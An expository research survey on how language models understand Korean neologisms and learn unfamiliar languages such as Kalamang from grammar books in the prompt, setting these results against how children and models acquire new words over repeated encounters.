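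3. Formation: The model chooses between five ways of forming a word, or answers that the word has no separable parts. *Ohaun* is an abbreviation of *oneul haru undong*, literally "today, one day, exercise". In a second version of the task, the model also gets the definition.

All the words in these tasks date from 2020 or later. A language model from a different company marks each definition as correct, partly correct or wrong. Only fully correct definitions count in the main results, and "don't know" counts as wrong.

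### Results before and after the cutoff

The table gives average scores for words from before and after each model's cutoff.

| Task | Proprietary, before | Proprietary, after | Downloadable, before | Downloadable, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition from the word alone | 34.7% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 1.1% |
| Definition with one sentence | 51.7% | 31.2% | 31.4% | 15.3% |
| Choice of word for a sentence | 91.1% | 83.3% | 76.5% | 59.8% |
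| Formation from the word alone | 53.9% | 48.5% | 26.5% | 27.1% |
| Formation with the definition | 57.2% | 59.3% | 25.1% | 31.1% |

The downloadable models did much worse, but they were small. Six have 7 to 9 billion weights and the other two have 32 and 33 billion, far fewer than either DeepSeek-V4 model. The results therefore don't show how the best downloadable models would do.

Given only the word, the proprietary models could define about a third of the words from before their cutoff, but only a ninth of the later ones. They probably guessed most of that ninth from the parts of the word, since they defined 19.5 percent of the later words whose parts make the meaning clear, such as "highball tribe", but only 1.9 percent of the most opaque ones. Models with a documented cutoff defined only 10 percent of words at least a year newer than their cutoff, so uncertain dates don't explain the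 low scores.

Seeing a word in one sentence raised the score for newer words by 20 points, but the models still failed to define more than two thirds of them. Many real sentences reveal little about a word's meaning. The example for *ohaun* shows only that it is good for self-esteem, which could equally describe a hobby or a diet. The strict scoring also misses some partial understanding. On 1,225 words that appear in both the definition and choice tasks, the proprietary models, when given a sentence, defined 50 percent fully correctly and 81 percent at least partly correctly.

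Among words that a model couldn't define from the word alone, a sentence using the word also helped more with older words. With the sentence, the proprietary models could define 39.8 percent of such words from before the cutoff and 25.8 percent of those from after it. One possible reason is that a model has stored something about an older word without having learned enough to define it.

The high scores on the choice task are weaker evidence of understanding. Proprietary models chose correctly for 85.9 percent of the words they couldn't define, but they may often have done so by ruling out the other options, since a second model had checked that none of the wrong answers fitted the sentence. The best model scored only 66 percent on a similar task in KoNeoBench, where one of the five options was a wrong answer chosen to seem plausible.

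The automated scoring is less reliable for definitions based on a sentence. In a sample, a human rater agreed with the automated scores for 91 percent of definitions based on the word alone, but 72 percent of those based on a sentence. The benefit of a sentence is therefore less certain than the drop after the cutoff.

Each model also ran once, with little or no reasoning, and had to answer ten questions at a time. More time to reason might help the models work out a word's meaning from its parts or from a sentence that uses it, but would probably help less with opaque words that were never in their training data.

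### Words from the cutoff year

Kim, Jeon and Lee compared five models over time and found that each could define only 13 to 30 percent of the words from its own cutoff year. They call this a striking regularity that holds whatever a model's overall ability. But the range is wider in their full results, from 0.5 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 30 percent for Gemini 3 Flash among the twelve models with a documented cutoff.

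The cutoff year also includes many words from after the cutoff date. Claude Sonnet 5's training data ends in January 2026, for example, so most words from 2026 are too new for it. It defined 12.6 percent of the words from that year, close to its 11.2 percent for all words after the cutoff.

The models could not define many words that had been in use for a year or more before their cutoff, and they did worse on the newer ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, with a cutoff in February 2026, defined 71 percent of the words from 2020 in the linguists' books but only 41 percent of those from 2024. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 59 to 28 percent over the same years.

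Models scored higher on words with more mentions in the Korean documents. Older words had more mentions, but this did not fully explain the effect of age. After controlling for mentions, each additional year of age was still associated with a 3.5-point higher score. The documents only roughly represent a model's training data, so the count may miss many of the texts in which older words appeared.

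### Why abbreviations are hard

How a word is formed also affects how much a model can work out from it. The table gives the proprietary models' scores on definitions of words from before their cutoff.

| Type of word | Example | Word alone | With one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word with an added ending | "highball tribe" | 39% | 56% |
| Sequence of nouns | "innovation-city goose dad" | 39% | 53% |
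| Borrowing | "longevity", from English | 37% | 57% |
| Compound | "heat-wave pauper" | 36% | 52% |
| Blend | *hokangseu* | 28% | 51% |
| Abbreviation | *ohaun* | 23% | 41% |

Blends and abbreviations are hard because much of the original wording is missing. Given only the word, a model may find the wrong original, as in the confusion over "TACO trade". Seeing the word in a sentence can help it choose between possible originals, and scores for blends rose by 23 points, more than for any other type in the table.

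Differences between word types also explain much of the variation between subjects. Given only the word, the proprietary models defined 37 percent of institutional terms, 32 percent of words from popular culture and 27 percent of colloquial words. Two thirds of the institutional terms are sequences of nouns, while half of the colloquial words are blends or abbreviations. Among words whose parts made the meaning clear, the gap between institutional and colloquial words was considerably smaller, although it did not disappear for every model.

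### Why a correct definition helps so little

On the formation task, providing definitions of older words gave the proprietary models only a small net benefit. It changed 12.0 percent of their answers from wrong to right, but 8.6 percent from right to wrong.

Kim, Jeon and Lee argue that models hold on to an existing analysis. As evidence, they point out that the definition added 5.3 points for older words the model couldn't define and only 0.2 points for those it could. But this would also happen if the models had already learned those definitions.

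In another test, models received the correct parts of the word as well as its definition. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3 Flash corrected only 20 to 31 percent of their remaining errors on older words. Claude Sonnet 5's overall score for these words fell from 80.9 to 70.6 percent. These results are better evidence that something other than missing information causes the errors.

Some of the remaining errors may come from the categories themselves. Models often confused compounds with words that have an added ending, and blends with abbreviations. The human annotators disagreed about the same distinctions, so the task partly tests whether a model classifies these words the way the researchers did.

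### Looking words up on the web

Kim, Jeon and Lee also tested whether web search could make up for missing knowledge. They gave three models words from after the models' cutoffs in three ways: alone, with one sentence, or alone but with access to the developer's search tool. They used only words for which they had a sentence. The first three percentages in each row show the share of definitions that were fully correct.

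| Model | Words tested | Word alone | One sentence | Web search | Partly correct with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53 | 23% | 42% | 70% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55 | 11% | 42% | 65% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 46 | 15% | 17% | 52% | 17% |

Search helped all three models much more than a single sentence did. With search, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than the 57.5 percent it reached from memory on words from before its cutoff. Its answers were at least partly correct for more than nine in ten words.

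Seeing a new word in a sentence barely helped Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which got one more word right, raising its score from 15 to 17 percent. Search more than tripled its score, probably because web pages often explain a new word directly, whereas a model has to infer the meaning from an ordinary sentence.

The models may have missed some words because they searched too little. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 3.2 searches for every five words and Gemini averaged 1.8, so they may not have searched for some words individually. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 5.8 but still scored slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the number of searches was not the only factor.

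Because the test has so few words, each score with search has a margin of error of about 12 to 14 points either way. The test clearly shows that search helps, but not which of the two best models uses it better. On the 46 words that were too new for all three models, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72 percent, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 63 percent and Gemini scored 52 percent.

For nine of these 46 words, no model gave a fully correct definition with search. For two of the nine, at least one model could define the word from an example sentence, so search does not always replace such examples.

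The test may also overstate how well search works for everyday slang. The researchers found many of the recent words through web searches, including searches for phrases that introduce a neologism, so these words are likely to have explanatory pages that a model can also find. An expression that a group of friends started using last week may have no such page.

### How people compare

KoAGE has no human baseline. Native speakers checked the collected words and the automated scoring, but they did not take the comprehension tasks. An ordinary Korean speaker might also struggle with many of these words, especially without seeing them in a sentence.

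Lee and colleagues tested people and language models on Korean neologisms. Their 1,785 words come from online news between 2020 and 2024. Ten linguistics majors and ten other native speakers answered 50 questions in each of four tasks, and nine models answered the same questions. GPT-5.4 scored highest among the models in every task.

| Task | Linguistics majors | Other speakers | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
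| Choose the missing word | 75% | 63% | 60% |
| Find the words behind a blend or abbreviation | 63% | 50% | 51% |
| Find the word with a different kind of meaning | 68% | 61% | 70% |
| Find the word from a different specialist field | 76% | 75% | 82% |

GPT-5.4 scored close to speakers without linguistic training on the first two tasks and higher on the others, but only its lead on specialist fields was statistically significant. Linguistics majors clearly beat it at choosing the missing word and taking words apart. People also made many mistakes, so a model that scored 60 percent was not necessarily 40 points behind a typical speaker. The test did not compare people and models on writing definitions.

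KoNeoBench and KoAGE score definitions on scales that measure different things, so KoNeoBench's much higher scores are not directly comparable with KoAGE's. On KoNeoBench, GPT-5.4 averaged 7.5 out of 10 when given only the word and 8.7 when also given an example. Three of the ten points are for clear dictionary style. Another two are for matching any praise or criticism in the reference definition, and a neutral answer gets both if the reference is also neutral. A well-written but completely wrong definition could therefore score five.

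*CNEO-BENCH* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on Chinese internet expressions and includes a human baseline for definitions. It collected 4,759 expressions, and three native speakers who knew internet slang well defined a sample of them without context. They were correct 86 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the best model, Kimi K2.5, and 51 percent for GPT-5.1.

The gap between people and Kimi K2.5 is probably smaller than the difference between these averages. The human sample contained equal numbers from the six largest categories, while the model's average covers the whole collection. Weighting the categories equally in both averages reduces the gap from 18 points to about 16. The human participants also knew this kind of slang unusually well, so a random group of Chinese speakers would probably have scored lower.

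Zhao and colleagues did not separate older words from those that appeared after each model's cutoff. Their collection includes established expressions such as "886", which sounds like "bye-bye" in Mandarin, so the gap can't come only from out-of-date training data. On abbreviations made from the first letters of romanized Chinese words, such as *yyds* ("forever legendary"), GPT-5.1 scored 47 percent and Kimi K2.5 77 percent. Experience with Chinese internet language seems to matter in addition to general ability.

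A model can define an expression without being able to restore its original form. Kimi K2.5 correctly explained one expression as a pun on the Chinese for "lost one's wits", but when it had to write the original phrase, it gave a similar word meaning "dementia". Among expressions based on similar-sounding characters, it failed to restore 28 percent of those it could define.

Example sentences also helped with Chinese. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 had all failed to define 1,058 of the expressions. Given one example sentence per expression, they could define 37 to 50 percent of them, and given three, 53 to 67 percent. But the sentences were written by a language model that had been given the definitions, so they may have revealed more than ordinary usage does.

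An earlier English test, *NEO-BENCH* (2024), contains 2,505 neologisms and covers definitions, missing words, translation and perplexity. Like the Chinese test and KoNeoBench, it does not separate each model's results on words from before and after the model's training cutoff. KoAGE is therefore more useful for comparing stored knowledge with what a model can learn from a sentence, while the Chinese test and KoNeoBench are better for comparing models with people.

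### How models coin words

KoAGE also has two coinage tasks, which use only words that the model could not define. In the first, the model gets the parts of a real neologism and has to build a word from them. Proprietary models produced the exact human word in 37 percent of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 63 percent. A single model usually formed the word the same way people had, for example by blending, even when its word was different.

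This similarity depends largely on giving the models the word parts. When proprietary models received only a description of the concept, they used the same method as people in just 43 percent of cases. A person who coins a word also has to choose its parts, so the first task tests only some of what coining a word involves.

In the second task, four copies of a model play members of an online community and discuss something that has no name yet. At least two copies of a proprietary model agreed on a name in 69 percent of cases, and in 21 percent of all cases the copies produced the human word or something close to it. Across all the models, 32 percent of the agreed names were abbreviations, compared with 16 percent of the human words.

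The instructions probably influenced these results. They included background on the community and a reminder of common ways to form Korean words. Without either, the three models tested coined a shared name in only 8 to 24 percent of sessions. The task also covers 25 concepts, so it is weak evidence about how groups of models would coin words on their own.

*How do Language Models Generate Slang* (Wu and Sun, 2025) compares more than 58,000 uses of English slang, generated by GPT-4o and the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 under different instructions, with 9,115 entries from the Online Slang Dictionary. The dictionary contained a fairly even mix of new words and old words with new meanings. When the instructions allowed either kind, the models produced new words much more often, although the imbalance was smaller when GPT-4o had to express meanings from the dictionary.

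KoAGE leaves out new meanings of existing words, although these make up a large share of the slang in the dictionary. A model could do well on KoAGE and still misunderstand a phrase like "let him cook".

Sex, money and swearing were prominent subjects in the human slang, while GPT-4o produced more words about energy, playfulness and surprise. Wu and Sun suggest that training models to avoid offensive content may have caused this difference. GPT-4o's new words also averaged 2.4 to 2.6 parts, compared with 2.0 for the human ones.

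Part of the contrast may come from comparing dictionary words with unfiltered model output. A word usually enters a slang dictionary after people have started using it, and short words may be more likely to catch on. The models' words had not gone through this selection. A closer comparison would also include words that people coined but that never caught on, which dictionaries rarely record.

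## Learning a language from one grammar book in the prompt

The models in the KoAGE test had already learned Korean, except for some of its newest words. Learning from a prompt is a much bigger task when the whole language is missing from a model's training text.

### The Kalamang experiment

About 200 people in Indonesian Papua speak Kalamang, which has very little written text. In 2022 the linguist Eline Visser published a 500-page grammar of the language. A year later, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues built a translation test based on the grammar and described it in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*.

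The model receives the grammar, a word list and a set of Kalamang sentences with English translations. *Cartridges* (2025) reports 375 of these sentences. The model then translates 50 new sentences in each direction. For comparison, a linguist who didn't speak Kalamang did the same task with the same materials.

Visser's grammar describes the language for other linguists and does not teach it step by step. For example, it breaks down the phrase *bal se sor=at na*, in which *bal* means "dog", *sor* means "fish" and *at* marks the fish as the object. A reader has to combine many such details to translate a sentence.

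The usual score for this test, chrF, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. Suppose the reference is "cats" and the model writes "cat". Both of the model's two-letter sequences, "ca" and "at", occur in the reference, so its precision is 1. The reference also contains "ts", so the model has produced two of its three sequences, a recall of 2/3. The formula gives recall more weight:

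F = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The result here is 0.71, or 71 out of 100. The full score covers sequences of one to six characters. A nearly correct word therefore gets most of the credit, but so does a sentence that lacks only the word "not", even though the omission reverses its meaning.

Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1 themselves. Their paper, *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, also gives the original scores and the score for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The Llama scores come from Meta's *Llama 4* page.

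| Learner | Material | English to Kalamang (chrF) |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the 2023 study | Selected parts | 45.8 |
| Linguist in the 2023 study | All | 57.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | Whole grammar | 59.1 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | Grammar and sentence pairs | 58.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | Half the book | 54.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | Whole book | 50.8 |

The 2023 model could not fit the whole grammar into its prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro could, because it accepts up to a million tokens, and it scored slightly higher than the linguist. But in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) write that Gemini did not match the linguist. The Gemini team also collected human ratings, which may explain the disagreement. No Kalamang scores seem to be available for the leading models of 2026.

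### How good is the human comparison?

A score above the linguist's shows only that a model did better than one beginner on 50 sentences. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) point out that the sentences are short and easy, and that the linguist may have learned from them during the test. In the Gemini study, the human learner, who was not fluent in Kalamang, rated both their own translations and the model's.

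Shaw and colleagues made a harder comparison with Kanuri, a language with about 9.7 million speakers in Central Africa. A linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri translated 102 English sentences using a dictionary and a 373-page grammar. GPT-4.1 translated the same sentences twice using the dictionary, once with the whole grammar and once with only the grammar's example sentences.

The linguist scored 19.3 on chrF. GPT-4.1 scored 19.2 with the examples and 17.7 with the whole grammar. Kanuri speakers then translated the translations back into English, and an English speaker judged whether these or a native speaker's version came closer to the original. On a scale where 100 means as accurate as native speakers, GPT-4.1 scored 29 with the examples and the linguist scored 27.

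GPT-4.1 and a trained linguist both often failed to convey the meaning in Kanuri. For example, GPT-4.1 turned advice to stay away from people who shout in public into a sentence about people who investigate where meetings take place. The Kanuri sentences were longer than simple textbook examples, and many needed vocabulary for specific situations. A model and a trained linguist can therefore get similar results from the same books, but those books were not enough for either to translate well.

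### Explanations or example sentences

A grammar book contains both explanations of rules and translated examples, so a model might learn mostly from the examples. Aycock and colleagues gave the explanations and the examples separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model in the same series as Gemini 1.5 Pro. They scored all 100 test sentences with chrF++, which also counts matching words and pairs of words, so these scores are not comparable with those in the previous table.

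| Material in the prompt | Approximate length in words | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,000 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,000 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 100,000 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples, word list and extra sentences | 29,000 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, word list and extra sentences | 113,000 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

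Leaving out the explanations made no real difference when the model translated into English, but lowered its score by about three points when it translated into Kalamang. Aycock and colleagues attribute this drop to vocabulary, because the whole book contains more of the words in the test sentences. Across all the prompts, the share of test words that appeared in the prompt predicted the score well. This could also explain why the model did better with the explanations alone than with nothing from the book, since a discussion of Kalamang grammar mentions many Kalamang words.

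Other experiments had similar results. Shaw and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, which scored 44.7 with the grammar, 56.7 with sentence pairs and 58.2 with both. The difference between the last two scores is within the margin of error. They also summarise *Back to School* (2024), which repeated the test on 16 languages with GPT-4 Turbo. In all but three cases, the model did better with only a dictionary and the example sentences than when it also had the full grammar.

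Aycock and colleagues don't conclude that models can't use grammatical information. They also had Gemini choose between real Kalamang sentences and versions with the words reordered. Gemini did best overall with the examples plus a standardised description of the language's grammatical features, such as its word order. This description was nearly as long as the book's explanations, so the form of the information seems to matter more than its length.

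### Invented languages

It is difficult to tell what a model has learned from a real grammar book because the examples and rules overlap, so some researchers have invented languages. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, disguised French and Latin by replacing their letters in a way that kept the regular endings. They gave GPT-4o-mini the dictionary entries for each sentence, plus either a grammar excerpt or only the examples from that excerpt. Most of the test words did not appear in the excerpts, so the model usually had to apply a rule to a new word.

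The explanations helped with simple rules. When the model reasoned step by step, it formed 66 percent of plural nouns correctly with the explanations and 15 percent with only the examples. Its accuracy fell to 3 percent when a feminine adjective was added, even with the explanations, and it got none of the most complex French constructions right.

Fine-tuning on worked solutions raised the model's accuracy to between 76 and 98 percent on the kinds of French rules covered in training. Its accuracy on disguised Latin, which was not part of the training, stayed at or below 3 percent. The training made the model much better at applying certain rules, but did not make it good at using grammars in general.

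Petty and colleagues went further by giving models no example translations. Their prompts contained formal rules for two languages side by side. For English and Japanese, such a rule could place the verb before its object in English and after it in Japanese, so "open the box" becomes *hako wo akemasu*, literally "the box open". The actual test used invented words, and an answer counted only if it was exactly right.

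GPT-5 was nearly perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Its accuracy dropped sharply as the grammars approached the several thousand rules needed for a human language, and noticeably for sentences of more than 20 words. Changes in word order hardly affected accuracy, but verb endings and unfamiliar scripts did. The models' most common errors were choosing the wrong word, making one up or leaving one untranslated.

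These results contradict the strongest interpretation of the Kalamang experiments, that models ignore grammar rules and only imitate examples. They also help explain why a real grammar adds so little. A real grammar is far larger than the ones models handle well, and its rules are written in prose. Aycock and colleagues' advice to collect sentence pairs first still holds for someone who wants a translation.

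Training can also make models better at using such materials. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, 2026) had small models translate several little-documented languages with a dictionary, example sentences and grammar passages in the prompt. They then trained the models to make translations with high chrF scores more likely. One model's score on Kalamang, which they had left out of this training, rose from 25.6 to 34.6. In separate runs that each left out one kind of material, the model scored 33.2 without the grammar passages, 27.3 without the example sentences and 26.3 without the dictionary.

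### Practising with new words

Children can learn a lot about a new word from a few sentences. Frank and the BabyLM organisers noted that models trained on a human-sized amount of text have generally lacked in-context learning. In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether small models could acquire one form of in-context learning through practice.

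They collected sentences that share a fairly rare word, such as "Susie learned to ski last winter" and "People ski on tall mountains where there's lots of snow". They then replaced "ski" with a placeholder and trained the model to predict each sentence from the ones before it. Because every practice word had the same placeholder, the model couldn't store a meaning for the placeholder in its weights and had to work it out from the other sentences. They alternated this practice with ordinary training on other sentences.

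Wang and colleagues trained one set of models on 5.8 million tokens of speech to children and another on 7.8 million tokens of BabyLM text, each roughly the amount a child hears in a year. For the test, the models had four sentences for each of four new words and had to choose which word belonged in another sentence. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

| Model | Words from speech to children | Words from BabyLM text |
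|---|---|---|
| Small model trained with this method | 72% | 77% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71% | 78% |
| Llama 3 8B after the same kind of practice | 79% | 87% |

So the small models matched Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on trillions of tokens. But they had been trained on almost exactly this task, while Llama received the sentences with the made-up word "dax", whose form may have given it misleading cues. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could match sentences by topic, for example by grouping those about snow, without learning much about the word itself.

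A further test reduced this problem by using sentences on unrelated topics. The model saw one sentence for each of two new words, such as a noun and a verb, and had to choose which word fitted another sentence. Llama was right 64 percent of the time before practice and 83 percent afterwards, while guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

Wang and colleagues improved Llama by adjusting only the numbers that represent the placeholder and the marker between sentences, leaving all the other weights unchanged, so most of the ability must have been in the model already. The small models are stronger evidence that a human-sized amount of text can be enough for this kind of learning, although they had many thousands of practice words and no child gets lessons like these. Llama 3 8B is small by current standards, so the comparison does not show that the small models would match today's best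 models.

### What a prompt can add to a primary-school education

Researchers can rarely tell whether a prompt taught an ordinary large model something or brought out something it had learned in training. To address this, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, restricted the training text to what American children learn up to fifth grade, at about age 11. They filtered a large collection of educational web pages by vocabulary, subject and difficulty, which left 88 billion tokens. They trained a model with 5 billion weights on the filtered text and an otherwise identical model on unfiltered text.

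LittleLearner can explain that gravity pulls things down, but it describes Schrödinger's cat, a physics thought experiment, as "a cat with two faces". It also does much worse than the unfiltered model on mathematics from later school years.

For the prompt experiment, Li and colleagues wrote three worked examples for each type of maths problem. The examples improved LittleLearner's results modestly on problems up to fifth grade and not at all on harder ones. Explanations had no effect at either level. Larger versions of the model and further training also helped mainly with what the curriculum covered, a pattern Li and colleagues call "elicitation, not acquisition".

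This seems to conflict with the Kalamang results, in which models used words they had not known before. The reason may be that translating from a word list combines new information with familiar skills, while algebra requires a procedure that LittleLearner had never learned. GPT-4o-mini's failure on disguised Latin fits this explanation, but no experiment has tested it directly. Li and colleagues used only mathematics problems in their prompts, and note that a model of LittleLearner's size may be worse at in-context learning than the largest models.

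The filter limited what LittleLearner's text was about, but the model still trained on far more text than a child could hear or read. Its 88 billion tokens are about 66 billion words, 660 times the BabyLM organisers' figure of 100 million.

### More like an adult learner than an infant

All the Kalamang material comes to about 113,000 words, which a typical child hears in six days at Frank's rate. No infant could translate anything after hearing that much, but the linguist could translate with this material because someone who already speaks a language knows what verbs and questions are and needs to learn only how Kalamang expresses them. A pretrained model starts with a similar advantage.

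Models and linguists therefore seem about equally sample-efficient on these translation tests if we count only the text in the prompt. But the models needed far more text than any linguist before they could make use of a grammar book.

Like adults, models learn a new language more easily if it resembles one they have already learned. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested translation from 21 constructed languages. One of them, Interlingua, takes its vocabulary from European languages, so a phrase like *esseres human* ("human beings") is easy to guess. Kotava's words don't resemble those of any natural language. When translating into English, models with downloadable weights averaged 35.2 on chrF++ for languages with borrowed vocabulary and 14.5 for those with invented vocabulary. Adding dictionary entries to the prompt raised one model's score by 5.1 points on the borrowed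 vocabularies and 9.8 on the invented ones, where its earlier training was less useful.

A model loses what it has learned when the prompt ends, whereas the linguist would remember at least some Kalamang the next day. Šnajdr and colleagues' trained model scored 34.6 on English to Kalamang with the materials in the prompt and 16.9 without them. With the materials, it translated one Kalamang sentence into English as "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold", which is nearly right. Without them, it produced "Rustam sees and hears the sound".

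Developers have to change a model's weights to make the knowledge last. *SIEVE* (2026) describes a way to train a model on the contents of a prompt and uses Kalamang as one of its tests. Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned a small translation model on the book's example sentences in an hour on one graphics processor. The model scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini 1.5 Flash with the whole book in its prompt. It scored 28.6 translating into English, compared with 34.4 for Gemini.

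## How many encounters a new word or fact takes

A single encounter is seldom enough for a person to remember a new word, or for a model to store it in its weights.

### What children keep from hearing a word once

Carey and Bartlett (1978), in *Acquiring a Single New Word*, tested how much three-year-olds remember of a word they have heard in passing. A nursery school teacher showed a child a red tray and an olive green one and said, "Bring me the chromium one. Not the red one, the chromium one." The child could fetch the right tray without paying attention to "chromium". A week or more later, another adult asked the child to find the chromium one among nine colours.

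Eight of the 19 children chose olive, but so did 6 of 20 children who had never heard the word, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A second test gave somewhat better evidence of learning. Eight children understood questions such as "Is cold a colour?", and four of them said that chromium was a colour but that the made-up word "tearval" was not. After two more encounters ten weeks later, 10 of the 19 chose olive. Only one child had learned the word completely, and eight showed no sign of having learned anything.

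Carey and Bartlett concluded that children learn a word in two phases. In the first, which they named fast mapping, a child learns a small part of the meaning from one or a few encounters. Learning the rest can take months. Fast mapping depends on what a child already knows. In another study they cite, children of about the same age who knew no colour words needed an average of 85 trials to learn to call red things "red".

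In later experiments, much of this early learning faded. Horst and Samuelson report in *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants* (2008) that two-year-olds were excellent at working out which object a new name referred to, but very poor at remembering it five minutes later. The children remembered some names if the experimenter also named the object directly.

*Remembering New Words* (Wojcik, 2013) describes a similar decline in three-year-olds. About 70 percent recognised a new word immediately after the lesson, just over 30 percent a week later and just over 10 percent after a month. In another version, the experimenter repeated the word, shook the object and had the children say its name. Just over 60 percent of those children remembered the word after a month. Repetition probably helped, but the experiment changed several things at once.

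### Learning words by reading

Older children also meet many new words in books. Unger and Sloutsky's *Dynamics of Learning New Words From Context* (2025) gives the example of a reader who has never seen a rambutan but can learn from the surrounding words that it is a fruit.

To measure how often this happens in ordinary reading, Nagy, Herman and Anderson (1985), in *Learning words from context*, gave 57 American eighth-graders either a spy story or a text about rivers, each about 1,000 words long. The students didn't know the study was about vocabulary. Afterwards they answered questions about 15 difficult words from each text, most of which occurred only once. Their answers about the text they had not read showed how many of the words such students already knew.

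The students had about an 11 percent chance of learning an unknown word well enough to explain it fully, and a 15 percent chance of learning it well enough to choose the right meaning from similar options. Nagy and colleagues calculated chances of about 5 and 10 percent per encounter from a comparable study of fifth-graders, who took the test two days after reading.

If every encounter with a word had the same chance P of success, the chance of knowing the word after n encounters would be:

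1 − (1 − P)^n

If a reader has a 10 percent chance of learning a word at each encounter, the chance of having learned it after ten encounters is 65 percent. The fifth-graders reached only 45 percent on the multiple-choice test, so later encounters seem to have added less than the first ones.

Even a small chance of learning a word from each encounter adds up over a year. Nagy and colleagues estimated that children in the middle grades read about a million words a year and meet unknown words 15,000 to 55,000 times, which would teach them 750 to 5,500 words. Other research put total vocabulary growth at 2,000 to 3,600 words a year, so reading could account for much of it. But the eighth-graders took their test soon after reading, and the three-year-olds' results suggest that people forget many words within weeks.

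### Practice with familiar words

Children keep improving at recognising a word long after they have learned it. *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood* (Frank, Marchman and colleagues, 2026) combined 26 eye-tracking datasets from 2,555 English-speaking children aged 6 months to 6 years. In these experiments, a child looks at two pictures, such as a ball and a shoe, and hears "Look at the ball!" The researchers measure how quickly the child looks at the ball and for how long.

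Older children were faster, more accurate and more consistent. Reaction times improved a lot at first and less later, as is typical of practised skills. Recognising familiar words quickly may also help children learn new ones. A child who instantly recognises "ball" in "Can you put the ball in the crate?" has more time to work out what a crate is.

Children who recognised words faster at the start had larger vocabularies and learned new words faster. But Frank and colleagues found no link between how much a child's recognition speed improved and how much their vocabulary grew. The data can't show whether fast recognition helps children learn words, whether a large vocabulary makes recognition faster, or whether something else causes both.

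How often a word appears affects when language models learn it much more than when children do. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, tracked when four small models learned 611 words from a standard checklist of children's vocabulary. A word's frequency in the training text explained more than 90 percent of the variation in when the models learned it. In children, frequency alone explained about 1 percent, though this understates its importance because children are late to say some very frequent words, such as "the". Children also learned words for concrete things earlier, but the models did not.

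### Tokens and training steps

A newly coined word rarely has its own token. Developers fix a tokenizer's set of tokens before they train a model, so the tokenizer has to split later words into existing tokens. It might split "skibidi" into "sk", "ib" and "idi". The model represents each token with the same list of numbers wherever it occurs, so it can't simply store the meaning of "skibidi" in the numbers for "sk". It has to learn that these three tokens in this order form a word, and then what the word means.

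Chang and Bergen left out 40 of the checklist's words because their tokenizer split them into several pieces. Their results therefore give little evidence of how models learn words that are split this way.

A model learns little from a single encounter with a new word or fact. Each training step adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions for a whole batch of text, which can contain thousands of passages, so one passage has only a small influence on the adjustment. Developers also keep each adjustment small, because a large one could damage what the model has learned from other text.

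Suppose one training step doubles the probability of the correct next token from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The model will still almost never produce that token. It needs many more such steps, and training on other text in between can undo some of the progress.

### Adding invented facts during pretraining

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) observed this process in OLMo, an open model whose developers publish copies saved at different points in training. They wrote 120 passages of invented facts, including one about a government of Mars, and continued OLMo's normal training with these passages added. Each passage appeared once, ten times word for word, or ten times in different wordings, with repeats 100 training steps apart.

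Each encounter immediately raised the probability of the correct answer, which then fell as the model trained on other text. The model forgot fastest at first, losing about as much of the improvement between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. With repeated encounters, the next increase came before the last one had faded completely, so the gains accumulated.

Repeating a fact in the same words produced larger increases than rewording it, but the model also forgot the fact faster. By the end of the experiment, the two methods had similar results. The model improved most at completing the exact sentences it had encountered, less at completing paraphrases, and least at combining facts from several sentences.

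A version of OLMo with 7 billion weights gained more from each encounter than one with 1 billion. But more training made no clear difference. The model gained no more from an encounter after 1.5 trillion tokens than after 170 billion. Frank's growth curves suggest that children, by contrast, need fewer encounters with a new word as they get older.

Chang and colleagues propose that a model can't learn a fact if its encounters with that fact are too far apart, however long training lasts. This limit, which they call the learnability threshold, would explain why models know so little about rare subjects, but they extrapolated it from experiments in which the encounters were close together. The threshold depends on the training settings. With smaller batches, the model gained more from each encounter but forgot faster, so encounters had to be closer together.

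### An illustration with 200 uses of a word

If a new word appears 200 times in a web crawl of ten trillion tokens, a model trained once on the whole crawl encounters it every 50 billion tokens on average. With batches of 4 million tokens, that is once every 12,500 training steps, which is 125 times the interval in the OLMo experiment.

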